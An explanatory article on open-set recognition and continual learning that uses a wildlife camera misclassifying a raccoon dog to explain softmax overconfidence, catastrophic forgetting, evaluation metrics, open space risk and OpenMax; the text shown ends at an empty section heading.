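# Open-set recognition and novelty detection in continual learning

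## Continual learning and the closed-world assumption

Open-set recognition and novelty detection handle inputs unlike anything a machine-learning model learned in training. An open-set classifier sorts inputs from known classes and rejects the rest, without side-information such as written descriptions of the missing classes. A novelty detector separates incoming data into learned and novel concepts, usually so that the model can learn from both. Continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks when most of the data from earlier tasks is no longer available. These subjects are connected because a model that stays in use for years will eventually receive new kinds of inputs, and training it on them tends to damage the abilities it already had.

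A wildlife camera in a European forest might use software that sorts its photographs into fox, badger and deer. If a raccoon dog walks past one night and a wild boar some months later, the software has no class for either. The raccoon dog is a fox-sized animal from East Asia, and *Long-term snow-track indices of a Finnish native mesopredator declined* describes it as the most common invasive mid-sized predator in large parts of Europe.

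Working software has had this gap. DeepFaune, a French collaboration that trains classifiers for such cameras, released version 1.2 of its tool in October 2024. The class list in DeepFaune's *EUR DF v1 2* has thirty entries, including fox, badger, wild boar, raccoon and dog, but not raccoon dog. The newer list in DeepFaune's *A collaborative project combining millions of images and artificial intelligence* has 43 classes and includes raccoon dog.

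The camera's software can label the raccoon dog a fox. It can also stop recognising badgers after somebody notices the mistake and trains it on raccoon dog pictures.

### Why a raccoon dog comes out as a fox

A neural network that classifies images works in two stages, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, write as f = g ∘ h. The feature extractor h turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which capture whatever visual properties helped to tell the training classes apart. The classifier head g then computes one number per class from the features, usually as a weighted sum. That number is the class's logit, and it can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

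p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The softmax denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the probabilities add up to one for any input x. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 2 for fox, 0 for badger and −1 for deer. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives 84.4% fox, 11.4% badger and 4.2% deer. Now suppose another photograph gets −6, −8 and −9. All three logits are far lower, but the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The network has no output for "none of these". The low level of all three logits might have served as a sign instead, but it cancels out in the division.

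The exponential in the softmax function turns small differences between class scores into large differences in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its highest probability averaged 91%. They also found that the highest probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so it helps to tell them apart, but it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the classifier is right.

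None of this does harm as long as every input belongs to one of the known classes. This condition is the closed-world assumption, which holds that the classes encountered in use are the same as those in the training data. If the animal in the picture must be a fox, a badger or a deer, then spreading 100% over the three is correct. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, call this the assumption of the dominant paradigm in machine learning and reject it as invalid in practice, because the real environment is full of things that no training set contained. If the animal is a raccoon dog, the probability that should go to no known class goes to the known class with the largest logit.

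A common safeguard is a confidence threshold. DeepFaune marks an image as "undefined" when its score is below a value the user sets, and leaves it for a person to inspect. But the raccoon dog, scored as 84.4% fox, would pass a threshold of 80% and enter the records as a fox.

Research on continual learning has been slow to drop the closed-world assumption, even though the field is concerned with a changing world. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature in *A holistic view of continual learning with deep neural networks* and found that benchmarks still tested models almost exclusively on data from the training distribution, although researchers had known since at least 1990 that neural networks are overconfident outside it. Newer and far more realistic work still makes the assumption. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*,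 Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 wildlife cameras over time, but their main experiments assumed that the list of species at each site was known beforehand. They reason that ecologists usually know the local fauna, which is fair but less convincing where a new species is moving in.

### Why the badger disappears

Once someone has identified the raccoon dog, the obvious remedy is to give the network a fourth output and train it further. The safest way to do this is to retrain from scratch on all the pictures, old and new. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), practitioners in industry tend to do this despite the cost. Continual learning deals with the case where retraining from scratch on all the pictures is not possible.

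In the definition of Kim and colleagues, a continual learner receives a sequence of tasks, each a set of classes to learn together, and loses access to all or most of a task's data once it has finished that task. For the camera, task 1 is fox, badger and deer, task 2 is raccoon dog and task 3 is wild boar. What makes the problem easy or hard is the information available afterwards, when a new picture arrives:

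- In task-incremental learning, each input comes with the number of its task. The model only has to choose among the classes of that task.
- In class-incremental learning, the input comes alone, and the model has to choose among all the classes of all the tasks so far.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give the example of a learner that first gets cats and dogs, then cows and horses. Under the task-incremental rules it never has to tell a cat from a cow. Under the class-incremental rules it does, although it has never had the two side by side in training. (Their remaining type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the classes fixed while the conditions change, as when the forest turns from summer to winter.) Nobody attaches a task number to an animal, so the wildlife camera is a class-incremental problem.

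The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Training on the raccoon dog pictures adjusts the weights to make −log p(raccoon dog | x) small for those pictures. If the training set contains only raccoon dogs, an easy way to do this is to raise the raccoon dog logit and lower the other three for every input. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the badger probability then falls on pictures of badgers too. The training set has no badger pictures, so the loss does not penalise this. The feature extractor's weights also shift away from the values that suited the earlier classes.

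Neural networks trained on new tasks forget earlier ones more severely than was expected. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made in learning a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not, since even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that lack of capacity is not the cause, because the same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them mixed together.

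Kim and colleagues sort the remedies into four families. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the training loss for changing the weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay methods keep a small buffer of old examples and mix them into the new training data. Generative replay methods train an additional network to imitate the old examples, or their features, and mix the imitations in. Parameter-isolation methods reserve separate weights for each task and protect them from later updates.

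How much a remedy helps depends heavily on whether the task number is available. The figures below come from 2022 experiments by van de Ven and colleagues. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Split CIFAR-100 divides a hundred classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. Each figure is the final accuracy, averaged over all tasks.

| Training method | Split MNIST, task number given | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
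|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3% | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| Regularisation (elastic weight consolidation) | 99.1% | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0% | 88.8% | 37.6% |
| Generative replay of images | 99.5% | 90.4% | 9.7% |
| Separate network per task | 99.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| All data at once (upper target) | 99.7% | 98.2% | 49.8% |

A network that labels every digit as one of the last two it trained on, and gets those two right, would score the 19.9% in the first row. Elastic weight consolidation, which estimates the importance of each weight and penalises changes to the important ones most, almost solves the problem when the task number is given but barely helps when it is not. van de Ven and colleagues suspect that regularisation fails here because it never lets the network compare classes from different tasks. A network can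 retain the difference between 0 and 1 while learning the difference between 2 and 3, yet not learn to tell 1 from 2. Replay does allow the comparison, and *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) still describes it as a strong and competitive option. Generative replay did well on digits but very poorly on photographs, which are harder to imitate. Parameter isolation avoids forgetting almost by construction, but something has to select the right weights for each input. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) lists failures of that selection and exhausted capacity among the reasons the approach remains hard to scale.

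An updated model can get worse even when it is trained on all the old pictures, so forgetting is not always the cause. At each of their cameras, Jeon and colleagues started from BioCLIP 2, a model already trained on a very large range of species, updated it on every labelled picture so far, and tested it on the next interval, typically the following month. On a sample of twenty cameras, plain updating lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, while changing only a small part of the model and correcting for the rarity of some species raised it to 82.2%. They attribute the drop to very uneven numbers of pictures per species and to changes in the animals and backgrounds between intervals.

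### Measuring the two failures

To measure how well a system detects unknown classes, researchers give every test image a novelty score and check whether the scores of known and unknown classes differ. The highest softmax probability can serve as this score, with a high value meaning "familiar". The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. For example, suppose three pictures of known animals score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two pictures of raccoon dogs, an unknown class, score 0.7 and 0.3. The known picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

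The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a camera in use needs a single one. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) measures performance at one threshold, and a lower value is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats known images as positives, so the FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of known images. For example, if the threshold lets through 19 of 20 known images and 3 of 10 images of raccoon dogs, an unknown species, the FPR95 is 30%.

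AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs and used its highest softmax probability to detect images from another collection. The AUROC was high, at 95.3%, but 34.7% of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. Papers also define FPR95 differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition as Liang and colleagues, but *MorphSNN* (2026) counts unknown images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

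Neither number depends on how rare the new species are, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose the camera takes 1,000 pictures of known animals and 10 of raccoon dogs, and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It flags 7 pictures of raccoon dogs and 50 of known animals, so about seven in eight alarms are false.

The usual measure of forgetting is average accuracy, the mean accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines this as the mean of R(T, 1), …, R(T, T), where T is the number of tasks and R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Suppose that after training on wild boar, the camera's software scores 60% on the task with fox, badger and deer, 75% on raccoon dog and 96% on wild boar. Its average accuracy is 77%. Each task has equal weight, however many classes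 it contains, so averaging by species would give a different figure, 70.2%.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model forgot old tasks or failed to learn new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second with a model that scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but the first model forgot the old task and the second didn't learn the new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also measure backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. If the software had scored 90% on the first three animals and 95% on the raccoon dog just after learning each task, it would have lost 30 and 20 points by the end, giving a backward transfer of −25 points.

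Average accuracy is a closed-world measure, since it covers only the tasks the model has already trained on. For example, if a model first learns to recognize wild boar in task 3, it could label every boar a deer before then without lowering its average accuracy.

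## Open-set recognition: rejecting unseen classes without side-information

Open-set recognition tests include classes that were absent from training, so a system trained without boars makes an error if it labels one a deer. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the task its first formal definition. It distinguishes classification, where a system chooses from a given set of classes, from recognition, where a system can identify some classes within a much larger space of things it cannot identify.

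One definition of open-set recognition starts from a single class of interest, say fox. The training data hold positive examples (foxes) and negative examples from other known classes (badgers and deer). The test data also include inputs from a larger universe U of classes that appear only in testing and that nobody lists or models beforehand. The classifier must therefore be able to answer "unknown" instead of always returning the most likely known class. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the problem for many classes in *Open-Set Recognition*. A model trains on images from a set C of known classes and is tested on images from both C and U. For each test image, it returns probabilities over C and a separate score for whether the image belongs to C.

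### Four kinds of class

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, sort classes by what a system received about them before use. Their names come from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". The raccoon dog can fall under any of the four, depending on what the camera's software had to learn from:

- A known known class has labelled training examples of its own. The raccoon dog becomes one when somebody labels raccoon dog pictures and trains the software on them as a fourth class.
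- A known unknown class has examples that serve only as negatives. The raccoon dog is one if its pictures sit in a folder marked "other" with hikers, cars and empty frames. The software learns to keep such pictures out of "fox" but has no raccoon dog class.
- An unknown known class has no training examples, but it does have side-information, meaning knowledge about the class in some other form. For the raccoon dog this might be a note that reads "fox-sized, short legs, grey-brown fur, dark mask across the eyes".
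- An unknown unknown class has neither examples nor side-information. The raccoon dog is one if nobody who built the software gave it a thought.

Open-set recognition deals with unknown unknown classes, but this terminology is not standard. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) uses "unknown known" for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

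Open-set recognition uses no side-information, unlike zero-shot learning, which needs it to name classes it has no examples of. A zero-shot system might learn from foxes, badgers and deer to predict attributes such as leg length and face markings. It can then name a raccoon dog in a new picture by comparing the predicted attributes with written descriptions of the unseen classes. Scheirer and colleagues point out that all such methods need a "coupling" between known and unseen classes. Training examples cannot supply it, so people often have to add it by hand. Open-set recognition needs no coupling, but it can only label the raccoon dog "unknown".

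Zero-shot learning still assumes a closed list of classes, though a longer one. Suppose a system has a description of the raccoon dog but not of the raccoon, which has a similar dark mask. Given a picture of a raccoon, a zero-shot system would probably label it a raccoon dog, while an open-set system should reject it. Someone has to foresee a class to describe it, although vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, now supply descriptions for a great many classes at once.

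Open-set recognition can use side-information about the known classes. Geng and colleagues suggest using it to roughly describe a rejected input. For example, the software might label an input as an unknown animal with a badger's mask and a fox's build.

### Three neighbouring tasks

A classifier with a reject option abstains when it would probably be wrong. Geng and colleagues separate this from open-set recognition because it still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more broadly, to cover both ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot separate the classes in some region, and novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction.

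The review by Zhang and colleagues describes two old rejection rules that measure very different things. Chow's rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Dubuisson and Masson's rule rejects an input x when the sum of p_i · p(x | i) over all known classes i falls below a threshold, where p_i is how common class i is and p(x | i) is how densely pictures of that class cluster around x.

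Suppose a blurred shape at dusk scores 0.05 for fox, 0.04 for badger and 0.01 for deer. The scores sum to 0.10, and the probability of fox is 50%. A raccoon dog, which belongs to none of these classes, scores 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.0001. These sum to only 0.001, but the probability of fox is 80%. Chow's rule, with a threshold of 70% on the highest class probability, rejects the blurred shape and accepts the raccoon dog as a fox. Dubuisson and Masson's rule, with a threshold of 0.01 on the sum, accepts the blurred shape and rejects the raccoon dog, as open-set recognition requires. A threshold on softmax probabilities works like Chow's rule, and Zhang and colleagues observe that it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

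One-class classification, common in anomaly detection, learns the region that the training data occupy and flags whatever falls outside it. If badgers are a known class, it labels a picture of one "normal", whereas an open-set system labels it "badger". Training a separate one-class model for each species would recover the names, but each model would be trained without using what distinguishes its species from the others. Geng and colleagues compared such models with a combined method that adds classifiers trained to tell the known classes apart. With ten letters of the alphabet known and the other sixteen unseen, the one-class models alone reached an F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) of 73.4%, against 85.7% for the combined method. The combined method also did better on handwritten digits and faces, but the one-class models scored higher on pictures of twenty household-type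 objects, with 88.0% against 84.5%.

Few-shot learning provides a handful of labelled examples of each new class. A few-shot learner given five pictures of raccoon dogs can name the next raccoon dog, whereas an open-set system that never received those pictures should answer "unknown". If neither system has pictures of wild boars, the few-shot learner has to assign a boar to one of the classes it has, while the open-set system should again answer "unknown".

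### Open space risk

The camera's classifier assigns every region of the feature space to fox, badger or deer, even regions far from any training picture. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, call this the over-occupied space problem. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate it with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Their boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds, and the classifier labels everything on the dog side a dog, including a raccoon.

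They measure the problem with the open space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here x is a point in feature space, and f(x) is 1 where the system recognises a known class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, the part of feature space far from all known data. S is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The numerator is the volume of open space the system labels as known, and the denominator is the total volume it labels as known. The ratio ranges from 0 to 1.

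Suppose that, on a single feature, the training foxes lie evenly between 4 and 6, the badgers and deer lie between 0 and 2, and S runs from 0 to 100. Open space starts one unit beyond the nearest known example, so above the foxes it runs from 7 to 100. The maximum-margin rule, "fox if above 3", labels 97 units as fox, of which 93 are open space, a risk of 96%. The rule "fox if between 3 and 8" labels 5 units as fox, of which 1 is open space, a risk of 20%. Both rules classify every training example correctly, so training error can't be used to choose between them.

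The risk of a one-sided boundary rises with the number of features. Scheirer and colleagues estimate it as roughly 1 − (r_y / r_o)^d, where r_y is the radius of a ball around the training data, r_o is the radius of S and d is the number of features. With ten features and r_o twice r_y, the risk is 99.9%.

Open space risk alone would favour a system that accepts almost nothing. The definition of open-set recognition therefore asks for the function f, out of a set H of allowed functions, that minimises the open set risk:

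R_O(f) + λ_r · R_ε(f(V))

V is the training data, R_ε is the empirical risk (some measure of error on that data), and the constant λ_r sets how much this error counts. The rule "fox if between 4.5 and 5.5" covers no open space but misses half of the training foxes. If R_ε is the share of foxes missed and λ_r is 1, this rule scores 0.5, which is worse than the 3-to-8 rule's 0.2. If λ_r is 0.1, the narrow rule scores 0.05 and is the better of the two.

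### Why the risk cannot simply be measured

The chance of mistaking an unseen class for a known one is what matters in use, but we can't calculate it without knowing how often unseen classes appear and what they look like, and we know neither. Scheirer and colleagues use volume as a stand-in, based on the principle of indifference, which gives all alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The formula needs the bounded ball S because an infinite space cannot have a uniform probability distribution.

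Even the volume is hard to compute. Scheirer and colleagues concede that computing R_O for a given f may be intractable, and their algorithm minimises a substitute, with a second boundary parallel to the first. Zhang and colleagues add that someone has to decide where open space begins. In the one-feature example, the rule "fox if between 3 and 7" has no open space risk and no training error, but only because open space was set to start one unit from the data. If it started two units away, the 3-to-8 rule would be just as good. A later definition places open space outside balls of radius r around the training examples, but someone still has to choose r.

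Volume also doesn't account for unseen classes that resemble known ones. A raccoon dog at 6.5 on the fox scale is not in open space, so a system can have zero open space risk and still label it a fox. Many later algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but Boult, Cruz and colleagues judged them insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks (*Learning and the Unknown*, 2019).

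Researchers estimate open-set performance by leaving some classes of a fully labelled dataset out of training and including them in the test set as the "unknown" classes. Geng and colleagues also recommend setting the rejection threshold by treating about a third of the known classes in the training data as unseen, so that the real unseen classes do not influence the threshold.

### Openness and its critics

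Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number, openness, for how open such an experiment is. Their formula involved the classes to be recognised as well as those in training and testing, and Geng and colleagues showed that it can come out negative. With 3 classes to recognise, 10 in training and 15 in testing, it gives 1 − √(20/18), or about −0.05. Their corrected version is

O* = 1 − √(2 · N_train / (N_train + N_test))

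where N_train is the number of classes in training and N_test is the number in testing, known classes included. When the two are equal, openness is zero. Six known classes out of ten give 1 − √(12/16), about 0.13. Twenty out of two hundred give 1 − √(40/220), about 0.57. For a camera with three known species out of five, openness is again 0.13.

Geng and colleagues also collected results on the standard benchmarks. The AUROC below is for the simplest detector, the highest softmax probability.

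| Benchmark | Known classes | Unseen classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 57.7% |

(For the two CIFAR+ rows Geng and colleagues print 24.4% and 61.5%, which leave the known classes out of N_test. The table applies the formula as they define it.)

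Openness predicts difficulty poorly on these benchmarks. The first three are equally open, but their AUROCs differ by thirty points. CIFAR+50 is far more open than CIFAR-10 but easier, probably because its known classes are all vehicles and its unseen classes are all animals.

The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so a comparison by Vaze and colleagues is cleaner. They took classifiers for 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a tree of categories, and used the tree to choose 1,000 unseen classes far from the known ones and 1,000 close to them. Openness is about 18% in both cases, but AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the close classes than on the far ones (72.8% versus 78.7% for one detector). Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unseen classes, which raises openness to about 59%, lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points. Vaze and colleagues object that openness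 depends on the number of unseen classes but not on their similarity to the known ones, and their Semantic Shift Benchmark grades unseen classes by similarity instead.

The extra classes have a tiny effect partly because AUROC averages over the unseen images, and drawing more classes at random from the same pool should leave that average about the same. The number of unseen classes affects the F-measure more. In the letter experiments, the F-measure of the method by Scheirer and colleagues fell from 81.5% with no unseen letters to 42.1% with sixteen. But each added letter also added images to the test, which gave the method more chances to mistake an unseen letter for a known one.

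Openness would not help the owner of the wildlife camera much either. It stays at 13.4% if a cyclist and a tractor replace the raccoon dog and the wild boar, although a tractor is much easier to tell from a fox than a raccoon dog is. The owner also cannot calculate openness in advance, since nobody knows how many new species will walk past. Geng and colleagues similarly criticize methods that set their rejection thresholds according to openness.

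### What a rejection achieves

If the software rejects the raccoon dog, the animal isn't wrongly recorded as a fox, and a person can look at the picture. But rejecting it doesn't change the software, so the hundredth raccoon dog is labeled "unknown" just like the first, and the wild boar gets the same label.

Geng and colleagues note that open-set recognition is not incremental and that few methods do anything with the inputs they reject. Class-incremental learning adds new classes but does not discover them, because it assumes that labelled examples of each one are provided. *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, a web page on research at the University of Illinois Chicago, treats rejection as the first of three tasks. The system must then find the unseen classes among the rejected inputs, by itself or by asking the user, and learn them without retraining from scratch or forgetting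 the old ones.

Finding the unseen classes is hard because a rejected picture may show a new species, a one-off oddity or a poor view of a known animal. Geng and colleagues point out that a method judging each picture on its own cannot tell an oddity from the first member of a new class. Known animals can also make up most of the rejected pictures. In the earlier FPR95 example, only 7 of the 57 flagged pictures showed raccoon dogs. Software that trained a raccoon dog class on all 57 would learn to call many of the foxes among them raccoon dogs.

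## How open-set classifiers bound what they know

### From a half-space to a bounded region

Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine to remedy the support vector machine's one-sided boundary. It keeps the original plane and adds a second, parallel plane on the other side of the fox examples. An input is classified as a fox only if it falls between the two planes.

The machine then shifts both planes to minimise a stand-in for the open space risk, which Geng and colleagues give as

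w / w₊ + w₊ / w + two margin penalties

Here w is the width of the slab, and w₊ is the smallest width that contains all the foxes. The first term grows as the slab widens, and the second grows as it narrows. If the foxes lie between 4 and 6, w₊ is 2. A slab of width 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest possible sum, and a slab from 3 to 8 scores 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. The margin penalties depend on the gaps between the planes and the data, and the user chooses their weights.

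The slab limits only one direction, because the machine computes a single weighted sum of the features and the planes bound only that sum. Suppose the sum is feature 1 plus feature 2, and the slab runs from 3 to 8. The machine accepts a fox at (2, 3), which has a sum of 5. It also accepts an input at (1002, −997), which has the same sum but resembles nothing in the training data. With two features the slab is an endless strip, and with more features it is endless in more directions. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, conclude that the 1-vs-set machine reduces open space risk but still occupies infinite space.

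In 2014, Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced the compact abating probability model, in which the probability that an input belongs to a class must fall towards zero as the input moves away from the class's training data. Any threshold above zero therefore accepts only a bounded region. For example, if the probability is 1 at each training example of a fox and halves with every unit of distance from the nearest one, a threshold of 1/8 accepts only inputs within three units of a training example.

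### Extreme value theory and the Weibull fit

The model does not determine how quickly the probability should fall. If it falls too fast, the system rejects foxes in odd poses, and if it falls too slowly, the system accepts raccoon dogs as foxes. The right rate depends on the least typical foxes, and a training set contains few of them.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such rare values. Averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of what is measured, and a similar result holds for the largest of many measurements. Suppose we draw n independent values from one distribution and keep the largest. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and scaled, settles into a definite shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reversed Weibull. We can therefore model the farthest foxes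 by estimating a few numbers that pick out one curve from a known family, without knowing how foxes in general are distributed.

Open-set methods usually fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances between a class's training examples and some reference point, such as the class average:

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 otherwise

Fitting sets the shift τ, scale λ and shape κ to the values that best match those distances. F(d) is then the estimated share of borderline foxes that lie closer than d. With τ = 2, λ = 1 and κ = 2, F(2.3) = 0.09, F(3) = 0.63 and F(3.74) = 0.95, so only about one borderline fox in twenty is as far out as 3.74.

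The Weibull-calibrated support vector machine, also from 2014, uses two machines per class. For foxes, the first is a one-class machine trained only on foxes, and the system rejects an input if this machine gives it a probability below 0.001. The second separates foxes from the other known animals and gives two Weibull-based estimates, the probability that the input is a fox and the probability that it is not one of the others. The system multiplies the two, picks the class with the largest product and rejects the input if that product is below a second threshold. The recommended threshold is half the openness, or 0.067 for the camera, so estimates of 0.5 and 0.1, whose product is 0.05, would lead to a rejection. The same thresholds apply to every class, even if foxes vary more in appearance than badgers do.

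The Extreme Value Machine sets boundaries using the other known classes. For each training picture, it fits a Weibull curve to the halved distances between that picture and the nearest pictures of other classes. A fox picture therefore gets a wide region if it is far from any badger or deer, and a narrow one if it is close to a badger. The risk is that an unseen class may lie in a wide gap between known classes. Geng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on the geometry of known classes when unseen ones may be arranged differently.

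Geng and colleagues note that there is no principled rule for how many of the largest distances to use when applying extreme value theory. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tuned this number for OpenMax, the method described next, on classes from ImageNet. The best values ranged from 250 to 1,000 distances per class. ImageNet has about 1,000 to 1,300 training pictures per class, so a "tail" of 1,000 covers most of the class, and the theory gives little support for such a fit.

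### OpenMax, step by step

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought these ideas to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax function without retraining the network. OpenMax uses the activation vector, the list of all the logits the network computes for a picture. Bendale and Boult reason that the whole list is informative, because a picture of a hammerhead shark should also raise the logits of other sharks, somewhat raise those of whales, and leave those of baseballs low.

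1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training pictures that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. For each class, measure how far those pictures lie from the mean, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new picture, rank the classes by logit and revise the top α of them (they used 10). The class in place i keeps a share 1 − ((α − i) / α) · F of its logit, where F is the class's Weibull value for the distance between the picture and the class mean.
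4. Add up everything taken from the logits. The sum becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the N + 1 logits. Reject the picture if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The printed algorithm has exp(−…) where step 3 has F. That would take the most from pictures close to the mean, and the accompanying text calls for the Weibull cumulative distribution, which is F.)

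Suppose the camera's mean activation vectors are (9, 3, 1) for fox, (3, 9, 1) for badger and (1, 1, 9) for deer. All three classes have the Weibull curve from the example above, and α is 3. An image of a raccoon dog produces logits of 6 for fox, 4 for badger and 3 for deer.

| | Fox | Badger | Deer | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 4 | 3 | none |
| Softmax probability | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | none |
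| Distance to class mean | 3.74 | 6.16 | 8.37 | none |
| Weibull value F | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Share of logit kept | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1 | none |
| Revised logit | 2.19 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 5.14 |
| OpenMax probability | 4.2% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 79.7% |

The fox logit drops by 3.81 and the badger logit by 1.33, and their sum, 5.14, becomes the logit for "unknown". The system rejects the raccoon dog. A typical fox with logits 8.5, 3 and 2 lies only 1.12 from the fox mean, so its fox logit is not reduced and the system assigns it a 99.6% probability of being a fox.

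The method also handles inputs with huge logits. With logits of 60, 40 and 30, softmax gives fox a probability of nearly 100%. But all three distances are enormous, so fox's logit falls from 60 to 20, "unknown" gets 53.3, and the system rejects the input.

Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in the space of activation vectors. The guarantee does not extend to image space, where two very different images can have similar activation vectors. It also does not cover unseen classes that fall inside the bounded region. If another raccoon dog produced logits of 8, 3.5 and 1.5, it would lie 1.22 from the fox mean and be assigned a 99% probability of being a fox. Bendale and Boult say that the system will probably not reject fine-grained variants of known classes, which is one reason they keep the extra threshold in step 5.

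The OpenMax evaluation used AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The test set held 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling images", synthetic patterns made to get high softmax probabilities. With each method at its best threshold, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did, about 4% of the total. A 1-vs-set machine on the same logits reached an F-measure of 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. However, half of the images to reject were fooling images, which OpenMax handles especially well. Real images of an unfamiliar animal, such as a raccoon dog, are harder for it to reject.

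### Shaping the features during training

OpenMax measures distances to class means, but ordinary training does not pull the features of images towards those means. Geng and colleagues cite this mismatch as a limitation, and several later families of methods change the training instead.

Prototype methods give each class one or more points in feature space, called prototypes, and add a loss term that draws each training image towards a prototype of its class. The system rejects inputs far from every prototype. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes many variants. Some learn the prototypes along with the network, some fix them in advance, and some use several per class so that a fox seen from the front and a fox seen from the side can have different prototypes.

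A class's reciprocal point represents everything outside that class. For example, the probability that an image shows a fox rises with its distance from the fox reciprocal point. An unseen animal should lie fairly close to all the reciprocal points. The best-known method of this kind, Adversarial Reciprocal Point Learning (ARPL), uses the largest distance to any reciprocal point as its familiarity score.

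Other methods make up unknown examples and train on them. OSRCI trains an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the known classes without belonging to any, then trains a classifier with one additional class for them. PROSER mixes the network's internal features of two known classes, such as fox and badger, without generating pictures. ARPL + CS, a variant of ARPL, adds generated "confusing samples". These methods can only prepare a classifier for the unknowns they generate. Geng and colleagues report that G-OpenMax, an earlier generator-based method, improved detection on black-and-white digits but made no significant difference on natural photographs.

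### The challenge from ordinary classifiers

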